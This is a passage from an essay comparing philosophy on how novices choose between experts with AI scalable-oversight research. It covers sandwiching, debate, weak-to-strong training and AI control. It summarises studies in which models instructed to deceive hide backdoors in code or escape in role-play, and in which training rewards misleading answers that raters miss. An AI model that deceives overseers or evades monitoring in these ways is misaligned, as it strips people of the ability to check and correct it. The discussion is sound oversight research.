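Levy is answering several philosophers besides Goldman, including Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 2011 that citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones without being able to assess the science. She ranks people by their standing in a field, from holders of a first degree up to active researchers with major grants and awards, and thinks a simple web search will reveal that standing. Levy replies that both sides of lasting disputes include people with excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences and an ally of the people who spread doubt about climate change.

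Johnny Brennan is more cautiously optimistic. In 2020 he suggested that novices could choose experts better by paying attention to how they choose. But he also asks how a novice could know that William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change, is speaking outside his field. Levy thinks the problem is even harder than Brennan allows, because climate science uses a lot of physics, so Happer's being a physicist doesn't show that he is outside his field. Alexander Guerrero has also proposed criteria for choosing experts, though Levy cites him in support of two of Levy's own objections, about smooth talkers and about incentives on both sides.

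Anderson thinks the criteria work but that political division discourages people from using them, so she recommends more conversation across party lines. Levy instead wants to make the signs more trustworthy. He points out that when buyers no longer knew sellers personally, governments and trade associations developed ways to vouch for goods, and he thinks we urgently need something similar for information.

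### When the checker can test the source

Levy's examples are mostly years-long public disputes, some kept going by people paid to confuse onlookers. Some of his points are weaker when the source is an AI system that anyone can question thousands of times.

One of Levy's examples is a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work well, you can tell he knows how to fit them, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy says finding out would take a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. With an AI system, the haematologist can do something similar in an afternoon. She takes 40 past patients whose platelet counts fell because of an infection and recovered on the old drug. She describes each case to the system as it stood before anyone knew the cause, and counts how often it recommends switching. A system that tells nearly everyone to switch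 may look good on patients who needed to, but it will fail this test.

Levy also says that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it. This is plausible for climate change, but not for an AI system that came out last month. The haematologist can tell whether two AI systems are independent by counting the mistakes they share on settled cases, without knowing how much specialists ought to defer to one another. This isn't trespassing, because she isn't deciding the disputed question herself.

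Testing doesn't answer his point about smooth talkers, which applies more strongly to a system that can argue fluently for either side. Testing also doesn't remove the need for trust. The haematologist relies on the laboratory that counted the platelets and the colleagues who diagnosed the infections, so she is extending her trust in them to the system, as Levy says people do. But few people dispute platelet counts, and she can send the same blood sample to two laboratories.

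A novice will struggle most to choose the test questions. Levy notes that dissenters can always say that a new case differs from the ones on which the experts succeeded, and that a novice can't tell whether they are right. Similarly, a patient who tests the system on 200 common blood disorders can't tell whether the results apply to her rare mutation. A haematologist is much better placed to judge which of those disorders resemble it. Levy grants in a footnote that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from scratch. The size of that difference will depend on what the checker already knows.

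### Kinds of expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have been classifying expertise since 2002. People have contributory expertise if they can do the work of a field, as a haematologist can. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) defines interactional expertise as the ability to speak a field's language as its practitioners do. People can acquire it by talking with practitioners for years, without ever doing the work. Sports coaches who never played have it, and so do many managers of technical projects. Reading isn't enough, because much of what specialists know, such as which published papers to ignore, comes up only in conversation.

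Referred expertise is knowledge of one field that someone applies to another. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, divide it into two kinds. A particle physicist can bring technical knowledge to gravitational-wave research, but has to become fluent in the new field first. A manager who has worked with scientists elsewhere can bring an understanding of scientists without becoming fluent. For example, she knows that people often claim that their favourite approach is simple and ready to use, and that every rival idea will fail.

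The same paper lists several ways to judge experts without being fluent in their field. The last column of the table applies each of them to medical advice from an AI system.

| Kind of judgment | Example | What it might catch in AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous: everyday judgment of people | Trusting an expert because of his manner | Very little |
| Local: knowledge of a particular place or institution | People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant doubted its reassurances because it had not always been open with them | A nurse knows that the records given to the system are unreliable |
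| Downward: knowing a little more than the speaker | Seeing that a protester is wrong to think genetically modified crops are radioactive | The system confuses two kinds of blood cell |
| Connoisseurship: experience of using something | A householder can tell whether someone has laid tiles properly | A patient knows that the old drug does not cause the side effect described |
| Referred: experience of experts in another field | A manager knows when to discount a strident claim | The system is far too sure of a new treatment |

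Experience of this kind can also mislead. Collins and Evans discuss parents whose children showed signs of autism soon after a measles, mumps and rubella vaccination. The parents knew better than anyone what had happened to their children, but that didn't qualify them to say whether the vaccine had caused the symptoms. Similarly, the patient may know every side effect of the old drug without knowing whether her mutation is responsible for them.

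### The gravitational-wave test

In the mid-1990s Collins began spending time with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that Einstein predicted. After nearly ten years he passed a test modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered questions about the field, and a panel of physicists tried to tell from the answers which of them was the physicist.

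The test's rules helped him. Nobody could ask a mathematical question, or a personal one such as who had supervised his doctorate. Editors removed signs of style from the answers, and the judges had to concentrate on the technical content. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, objects to the ban on mathematics. The two sociologists had defended it by saying that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many hardly need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thinks the book relies too much on a single case study, and that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

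Collins's own experience is evidence for the reviewer's side. He once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which led to a heated argument with the physicists, and he later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. The test showed that he could talk about the field as its members do, but it didn't require him to find mistakes in answers, which a checker also has to do.

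Collins and Evans have a bolder hypothesis, that someone could in principle become as fluent as a practitioner through conversation alone. They tested it on people who had been blind from a very early age and were surprised not to find where it failed. They now think it needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

### Asking the right question

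An argument Collins had in 2000 shows better than the test how fluency can help a checker. Barry Barish directed LIGO, which was preparing to search for gravitational waves with detectors 4 kilometres long. A disaffected LIGO scientist thought the team should have done more research on a 40-metre prototype first, in case the large detectors had noise nobody had foreseen. Barish replied that the prototype's noise was already low enough. He said a detector a hundred times as long would be a hundred times as sensitive for the same noise, so only engineering remained.

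Collins asked Barish whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into a detector. Barish said it hadn't, and that the large detectors would need the extra light. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could produce noise of its own. Barish answered "Of course", but said this would be a technical problem, not a fundamental one. Barish won the argument in the end, since LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015. But Collins had found a gap in a case that would have convinced most outsiders, and made Barish say which kinds of noise his argument covered.

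When Collins wrote up the conversation, he stopped before his own question and challenged readers to guess it. Readers who had followed everything so far but couldn't guess it would learn that a clear explanation had made them feel they understood more than they did. The patient can do the same with an AI system's explanation by writing down the objection she thinks a specialist would raise next, then asking the haematologist for hers.

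Someone fluent in a field also knows what its members ignore. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design, and asked whether they would follow it up. One of them said of its author, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They still ignored it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's papers mostly cited one another, and they regarded the paper's attack on relativity as long out of date. If an AI system cited this paper, a novice would find that it existed and said what the system claimed, but might not learn that specialists had ignored it.

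Collins has also used his fluency to question AI systems. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues asked several models to write up an imaginary discovery, in which LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the models noticed that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole. Newer models may do better, but Collins, who is not a physicist, knew what to ask.

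A referred expert notices other things. A statistician who knows no haematology can see that a trial had only 12 patients, or that the researchers changed its main measure halfway through, but she may not know whether a rise of 20,000 platelets matters to a patient. Levy sees nothing wrong with experts questioning the conclusions of a neighbouring field, and objects only when they settle its questions on their own assessment. The statistician should therefore pass on her doubts and leave the verdict on the treatment to someone else.

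### Fluency without practice

Fluency has been a useful sign of knowledge because a person who talks like a haematologist has usually spent years among haematologists. If 90% of real specialists and only 5% of impostors sound fluent to another specialist, a real specialist is 18 times as likely as an impostor to sound fluent. If 99% of reliable AI systems and 97% of unreliable ones sound fluent, a reliable system is only about 1.02 times as likely to sound fluent, so fluency is almost no evidence of reliability.

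Collins and colleagues tested how this could mislead people. They configured a version of GPT-5.1 to follow fringe physics papers, and two physicists marked its answers and those of the ordinary model out of ten. The ordinary model's answers scored between 6 and 10, and the fringe version's scored close to zero. The researchers didn't test any members of the public, and the physicists who gave the marks had chosen the fringe papers themselves. Still, the three researchers who weren't physicists say they couldn't have told the two versions apart without help, even though they had worked on the project.

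Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that models lack expert judgment because they learn mostly from written text, while specialists learn what to take seriously by talking in small groups that know and trust one another. New ideas may exist only in conversation at first, so Collins and Thorne expect models to be reliable about settled science and unreliable about the newest work. They admit that models may pick up some of the specialists' standards from their writing.

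Their main experiment uses the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025 they asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch, and all 20 said yes without considering that the contestant might prefer a goat. They also analysed answers from ten people, all of whom considered that possibility.

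This is weak evidence about what models understand. Switching is the right answer if the contestant still wants the car, and the question doesn't include that detail. Collins and Thorne excluded four of their 14 human replies, two for giving no reasons. The models are also about a year and a half old.

Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to get cleverer only because people write more for them to learn from, and that models fail when a question is really new. The mathematical proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 count against this, since nobody had written those proofs before. Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to research in fields where everyone agrees on the rules, and mathematics may be one of them. There is less agreement in medicine, so their doubts may still apply to the patient's mutation. Either way, the checker has to test a system to find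 out what it can do, because she can't judge that from its language.

### Staying fluent in a field that AI leads

Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise, a person's command of a field's language, would wither or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, though they say this still needs testing. If they are right, a human checker could lose her fluency in a field where AI systems do most of the work.

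Even if an AI system diagnoses rare disorders better than any doctor, doctors will probably go on examining patients and telling each other what went wrong. A checker who takes part in those conversations can notice when the system relies on a trial that doctors don't trust, even if she can't match its diagnoses.

Mathematics is a more worrying case. Dana Moshkovitz has contributory expertise on the Unique Games Conjecture, but she was not immediately fluent in the argument of OpenAI's proof. Mathematicians may catch up with AI proofs, as they have with difficult proofs by people, unless new ones arrive faster than they can read them. Even in a field that advanced at the pace of human research, Collins took nearly a decade to become fluent.

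A checker could also try to learn from the AI systems themselves. Collins and Evans's theory seems to allow this, since they hold that conversation alone can teach someone to understand a practice. But she would pick up ideas about which results matter and which objections are silly from the system she is supposed to check, and probably some of its mistakes, so her approval would be weak evidence that it was right. She could reduce this problem by learning from one system and checking another, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes.

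### Choosing a checker

The patient should choose checkers according to the claims she needs checked. A statistician can assess the two trials. Someone fluent in the field, perhaps a research nurse who has spent years in haematologists' meetings, can tell the patient whether specialists take them seriously. Only someone who has studied the mutation or treated people with it can say much about how it affects the old drug, and she may not be able to find such a person.

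The most useful checker may have no formal qualification. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists who studied fallout in Cumbria, in north-west England, treated it as a problem of radioactive isotopes, soil and plants. According to Collins, Evans and Weinel, they left out the local sheep farmers, whose knowledge of managing sheep there was also needed. Past distinction is not enough either. Collins and Evans partly blame scientists with out-of-date expertise for President Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women in South Africa.

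A hospital that checks many AI recommendations can gain more from a second kind of expertise than from a second expert of the same kind. Suppose that 12 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. Six misuse statistics, four rely on papers that specialists ignore, and two are wrong about how a mutation works. A statistician who catches 80% of the statistical errors will find about five of the 12. Adding an equally good statistician, who makes independent mistakes, raises this to about six. Adding someone fluent in the field instead, who catches three of the four errors that come from ignored papers, raises it to about eight, though neither pair catches the errors about mutations.

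The hospital can test candidates before relying on them. It gives each one 40 old recommendations whose outcomes it knows, half of them wrong, and counts the errors they catch and the sound recommendations they object to. Both counts matter, because someone who objected to everything would catch every error. The table shows two possible results and what each checker's opinion would be worth if the system were right 90% of the time.

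| Checker | Errors caught | Sound answers objected to | Chance the system is wrong if the checker objects | Chance it is wrong if the checker doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 28% | 4% |
| Haematologist | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 65% | 2% |

When the statistician objects, the system is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the hospital should investigate before it overrules the recommendation. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 answers of each kind. A test like this could also help settle the dispute between Collins and his reviewer, if a fluent sociologist and a physicist from another field both looked for errors in the same gravitational-wave papers.

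The patient can probably see only one person before the end of the week. Her main doubt is still whether the trial results apply to someone with her mutation, so a doctor who treats such patients would help her more than an excellent statistician.

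## How scalable oversight relates to the novice's problem

A company training a medical AI system needs people to judge its answers, but on some questions it can't hire anyone who knows enough. Researchers call the study of this problem scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, where the scarce resource is people's time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues defined it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform us on most skills relevant to the task. Under this later definition, people are short of knowledge, as the patient is.

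### Keeping the experts until the end

Testing an oversight method requires someone who knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists, an arrangement called sandwiching. An experiment has four steps:

1. Non-experts use the method to get reliable answers from the model, without any help from the experts or anything the experts have written.
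2. They stop when they are convinced that the answers are good.
3. The experts grade the result against what the model achieves under their own supervision.
4. The researchers change the method and start again.

The aim is to find a method that works the first time, so that people can eventually use it where no experts exist. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice. They are in the same position as a patient, except that someone will eventually check their results.

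Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. One group of five people answered difficult exam questions. Another group answered questions on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Both groups worked with a chat model's help and then without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
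| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the model or people working alone, but the experiment was easier than the patient's situation. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best person in each group, who had scored higher alone than the model did. The remaining participants were overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

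Later results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which giving human judges extra help was no better overall than letting them question a model freely. The model was already accurate, which left less room for improvement, and experts rated much of the AI-written guidance in the second study unhelpful.

### Goldman's list and its technical counterparts

Each kind of evidence on Goldman's list resembles some method in AI research, though the resemblance is closer for some than for others.

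| Goldman's evidence | Technical counterpart | Where the match holds | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Debate | A judge weighs cases she could not have built herself | If both debaters are copies of one model, winning is no sign of greater expertise |
| Agreement (numbers) | Ensembles of models or overseers | Agreement is useful only if the members make different mistakes | A developer can choose the members and measure their overlap, but a novice usually can't |
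| Meta-experts | Amplification and recursive reward modelling | Trust passes along a chain from sources someone has already checked | The developer has to build the meta-experts, and they can inherit its mistakes |
| Interests and biases | AI control | Neither takes the word of a source that may want to mislead | Control limits the harm a system can do, without showing whether its answers are true |
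| Track record | Training on checkable tasks | Both start from answers that somebody has graded | Once a system has trained on the graded answers, its score on them is no longer good evidence |

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, asking a model each one and combining the replies. The developer trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the new model to help with still harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, people rate a model's answers with help from an assistant that points out things to consider. They train the assistant in the same way.

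Similarly, a scientist who has judged some colleagues against her own opinions can use their opinions to judge others, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. Amplification and recursive reward modelling extend this into a longer chain that starts from people's own judgments.

The patient can't start such a chain, because she has no opinions about haematology that she trusts. A developer can start one if the hard question breaks down into questions that people can answer, as a long calculation does. The account of her mutation may not break down this way, because every way of splitting it could leave a question about a fact that none of the people answering has observed. Mistakes can also pass down the chain, because each new assistant learns its standards from people using the previous one, whereas a haematologist who vouches for a colleague learned medicine at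 least partly separately from him.

Ensembles can combine people who each know only part of a subject. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Suppose each question has four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that is wrong 30% of the time will pick the diagnosis she rules out in a third of those cases, or 10% of the time. An evaluator who observes this 10% rate can multiply it by three to get a 30% error rate, or 70% accuracy, without being told any right answers. This works only if the specialists are right about what they rule out and their choice is effectively random.

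People and models can also divide the work. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a model was more accurate than human raters on the items where it was confident and less accurate on the rest. Giving each item to whichever was likely to do better gave better results than using either alone. A novice could copy this only if she knew that the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on her kind of question.

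Researchers in AI control design safeguards that should hold even if a model is deliberately trying to defeat them, so they don't need to know its motives. *Comprehension Audits* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety case (a structured argument that a deployment is safe) based on such safeguards. A company usually still wants to use its own model even when it suspects the model, whereas someone who thinks an expert witness is taking bribes can ignore him.

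### What changes when the checker trains the source

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) describes scalable oversight as a search for training protocols that let people give accurate training signals to superhuman AI. An overseer's verdict in such a protocol changes the source through training, while the patient's verdict changes only what she believes and does, unless she is also rating the answer for the company that made the system.

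This makes the overseer's mistakes more serious. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are misleading in a way that raters tend to miss, so that they approve 90% of these answers but only 60% of the others. A user who never notices the problem is misled 2% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its approval rate. The odds of a misleading answer then rise by half each round, and after ten rounds such answers make up 54% of all answers. Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, but Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models show that rewarding unchecked answers can have this kind of effect.

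Unlike the patient, an overseer who finds a system's answers too hard to check can also have the system trained to give more checkable ones, as Kirchner and colleagues did with school mathematics.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes two ways to think about scalable oversight. One is to look for a training method that makes honesty a model's best policy. The other is mechanism design, the study of rules that give participants a reason to behave as the designer wants, but Goldman's novice can't set the rules for the experts she hears.

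### Guarantees, rivals and copies

Goldman asks whether a novice can justifiably find one expert more credible than another. He calls his paper exploratory and doesn't promise that a novice who judges well will reach the truth. Researchers in scalable oversight look for bounds on the overseer's error that hold whatever the source does, as in an interactive proof. They do this because a very capable system might search for whatever mistakes its overseer tends to make. An overseer who is right 99% of the time on ordinary answers may do much worse on answers a system has chosen to fool her.

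*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for AI agents. Several weak overseers score each proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The further an action's scores are from the default's, the larger its penalty. The method increases the penalties after a harmful outcome and reduces them slightly after a harmless one. Under mild conditions, this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target, even if an adversary picks the situations.

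The guarantee covers the average over many actions, so any single action may still do harm. The method also requires finding out afterwards whether each action was harmful, so it can't help with a claim whose truth nobody ever discovers.

The sources differ too. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. Without knowing anything about the crime itself, the juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and test their eyesight. A novice can compare two human experts in a similar way, because they have separate careers, employers and records of past answers. If an overseer stages a debate between two copies of one model, whatever she learns about their training and past accuracy applies equally to both. That leaves her with only their arguments, while Goldman's novice would also have four other kinds of evidence.

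### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, mistakes included, as a stand-in for people training a system more capable than themselves. GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model, because it already had much of the relevant knowledge and the answers mainly showed it which task to do.

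Burns and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers but would score 90% after training on correct ones, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions. Results were particularly poor for reward modelling, or predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is close to what developers need for training assistants. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them.

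Later work helps explain both the gains and their limits. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) found in theory that the student's gain roughly equals how far its answers depart from the teacher's, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would gain nothing. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered much of the gap when the teacher was nearly as good as the student could become, but little when the teacher was far behind. This is discouraging if the teacher is a person and the student is far ahead of everyone.

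The method has no counterpart on Goldman's list, since a novice doesn't teach the expert she consults. She also couldn't use it to decide whether to believe the result. A developer without the right answers could see that the student's answers differed from its teacher's, but not which differences were improvements.

### When the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success rate of oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop or detect the other, the Houdini. They used the results to give each model two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where users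 vote for the better of two replies.

They used these trends to estimate the Guards' chance of success against a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot code with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
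| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the estimate for Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. Debate's estimate is still much the highest, and some later papers cite it as the best game, but random players almost never win the others. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew, with Debate levelling off near 50%.

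The estimates already assume that overseers work in steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step must succeed. Suppose each side gains one game point per point of general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. A Guard facing a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With ten steps of 40 points, all ten succeed only 31% of the time, because there are more chances to fail. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues found that a single step is usually best.

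The danger also depends on the task. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing malicious code that worked, but not at hiding it from the Guard. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained no advantage.

These results come from 2025 models instructed to deceive, and they assume that the steps are independent. The general rating also depends on users' votes, so it may partly measure how well a model pleases people. The percentages aren't reliable as forecasts, but they show that a method that works when the source is slightly ahead of the checker may fail when the source is far ahead.

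### Debate as a training signal

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak judge decide which answers deserve a reward. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem and the answer, so the debaters had no hidden text to reveal.

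The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
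|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge did not check the objections. Those judges tended to summarise what the critic had said, much as a patient might repeat a specialist's opinion without looking anything up.

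In the three successful pairings, debate cut judges' approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer the most important mistake in training, because it rewards the reasoning behind that answer, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made almost no difference.

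Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the judges' verdicts and trained no model on them. Their tasks have answers that a computer can check, so it is unclear whether the result carries over to questions like the patient's. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though companies don't publish everything about how they train their models.

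### Can debaters learn what is true?

Much of the theory of debate is about which problems a weak judge could settle if the debaters played perfectly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. They also doubt that computing power will be AI's main advantage. Physics probably limits every computer in the same way, so even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems. They think AI's main advantage is more likely to be knowing facts that people haven't learned. This describes the patient's situation better than the usual theory does, since no amount of calculation would tell her the effect of her mutation.

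One of their examples shows how training can go wrong. A judge hears the same yes-or-no question every round, and the proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. If it gives the first argument, the judge rules for the truth whatever the opponent replies. If it gives the second, the judge accepts the opponent's answer. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only when it loses.

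If the opponent always objects, the proposer loses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right answer and the decisive argument. If the opponent always agrees, there is a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, wins every round and never learns. The usual objective, minimising losses in the worst case, doesn't rule out an opponent that always agrees, because in the worst case every opponent loses every round. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the losses the opponent could have avoided.

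In one constructed case, two opposed debaters can be wrong on half the questions, however long they train, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake. This shows that competition isn't always the best way to learn, but it doesn't show that competition usually fails.

Their result about judges who make mistakes is more worrying. When a learner sees the true answers but a few are corrupted, it makes roughly one extra mistake for each corrupted answer. A learner that sees only the judge's verdicts can make many more. In the cases they construct, if it would make up to ten mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, its total can grow in proportion to ten times the number of wrong verdicts.

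Their model still leaves out much of the novice's difficulty. It assumes that the judge's rules define the truth and that the debaters have to discover those rules. But a judge who lacks the relevant facts, as the patient does, might have rules that favour a false answer however well both sides argue.

### What each field explains better

Scalable oversight has a better way to find out whether a checking method works. Goldman and Levy disagree about whether novices can use the evidence on Goldman's list, and they argue mostly from examples. A sandwiching experiment could test much of what they dispute. Researchers could give novices credentials, track records and rival arguments on questions that specialists have already settled, and count how often each kind of evidence leads them to the right expert.

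Philosophy gives a better account than scalable oversight research of when a second opinion is evidence. By Goldman's formula, a consultant's support for its own answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the consultant argues for that answer whether or not the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues found that, on the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help as much as adding a critic.

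The formula also suggests that a critic can be useful without being more accurate than the judge. If each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree. A developer who compares only their accuracy could therefore reject a useful critic.

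## Combining the checks and deciding how far to rely

Goldman's formula for combining two opinions also works for combining different kinds of check. Suppose a hospital group treats 4,000 patients a year for low platelet counts, and an AI system recommends replacing the old drug with the new one as the standard treatment. The group's board needs to know how likely the new drug is to be better for its patients, and whether that is likely enough to act on.

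### Multiplying the ratios

About half of the protocol changes that the board has considered in the past turned out to be improvements, so it starts at even odds. It then has three pieces of evidence:

1. The recommendation, weighted by the system's track record. The board gave the system 40 old protocol questions whose answers the hospitals had learned but never published. Switching had proved right in 20 of them. The system recommended switching in 15 of those 20 and in 3 of the other 20, so it is five times as likely to recommend a switch when switching is right (75% against 15%).
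2. The argument. The board's doctors find it convincing. They estimate that 90 of every 100 right recommendations would come with an argument this good, and so would 60 of every 100 wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5.
3. The cross-examination. The system answered the doctors' questions without a mistake. They estimate that 80 of every 100 right recommendations would survive such questioning, and 40 of every 100 wrong ones, a ratio of 2.

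The recommendation moves the odds from 1:1 to 5:1. The argument raises them to 7.5:1 and the cross-examination to 15:1, a probability of about 94%. Bad results count in the same way. If the system had made a mistake under questioning, the likelihood ratio would have been 20/60, or a third, and the odds would have fallen from 7.5:1 to 2.5:1.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The board can multiply 1.5 by 2 only if the argument and the cross-examination are conditionally independent. They may not be, because a system that writes fluently tends to do well at both, whether or not it is right.

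If the two results were independent, 72 of every 100 right recommendations would pass both tests (90% of 80), and so would 24 of every 100 wrong ones (60% of 40), for a combined ratio of 72/24, or 3. But a fluent source may get the same wrong recommendations through both tests. If, say, 36 of the wrong ones pass both and 72 right ones still do, the combined ratio is only 2, and the board's odds that a recommendation is right are 10:1, or 91%. If every wrong recommendation that survives questioning also has a convincing argument, 40 pass both and the odds are 9:1.

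Readers may also overrate fluent reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links a model's displayed reasoning to users feeling that the model is superior to them and deferring to it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes people who defer because it is easiest from those who defer because of reliable signals and those who defer because of misleading ones. It describes misleading signals as especially damaging, since they can fool even careful users when they are by-products of how the model generates text.

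The board can measure the overlap by having the system defend recommendations the hospitals already know are wrong and counting how many pass both tests. It can reduce the overlap by having one doctor read the argument and another, who hasn't seen it, compare the system's answers about the trials with the published reports.

The ratio of 5 is uncertain too, because it depends on 3 wrong recommendations out of 20. If another 20 questions had produced 5 wrong recommendations, the ratio would be 3 and the board's odds 6:1. If they had produced 2, the ratio would be 7.5 and the odds 15:1. The starting odds matter just as much. If only a quarter of past changes had been improvements, the same evidence would give a probability of 77% instead of 91%. The board should therefore ask whether its decision would be the same for all plausible ratios and starting odds.

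### Why 94% can be too low

Suppose that if the system is right, the new protocol will prevent about 2 serious bleeds a year. If the system is wrong, the new drug will cause about 40 dangerous clots. The board considers a clot as bad as a bleed, so a wrong answer would do 20 times as much harm as a right answer would prevent.

If p is the probability that the system is right, switching is worthwhile on average when 2p is greater than 40(1 − p), which requires odds above 20:1, or a probability above 20/21 (about 95%). At 94%, the switch would prevent 1.9 bleeds a year on average and cause 2.5 clots. At 91%, it would prevent 1.8 and cause 3.6. For every set of figures above, the board shouldn't adopt the protocol yet.

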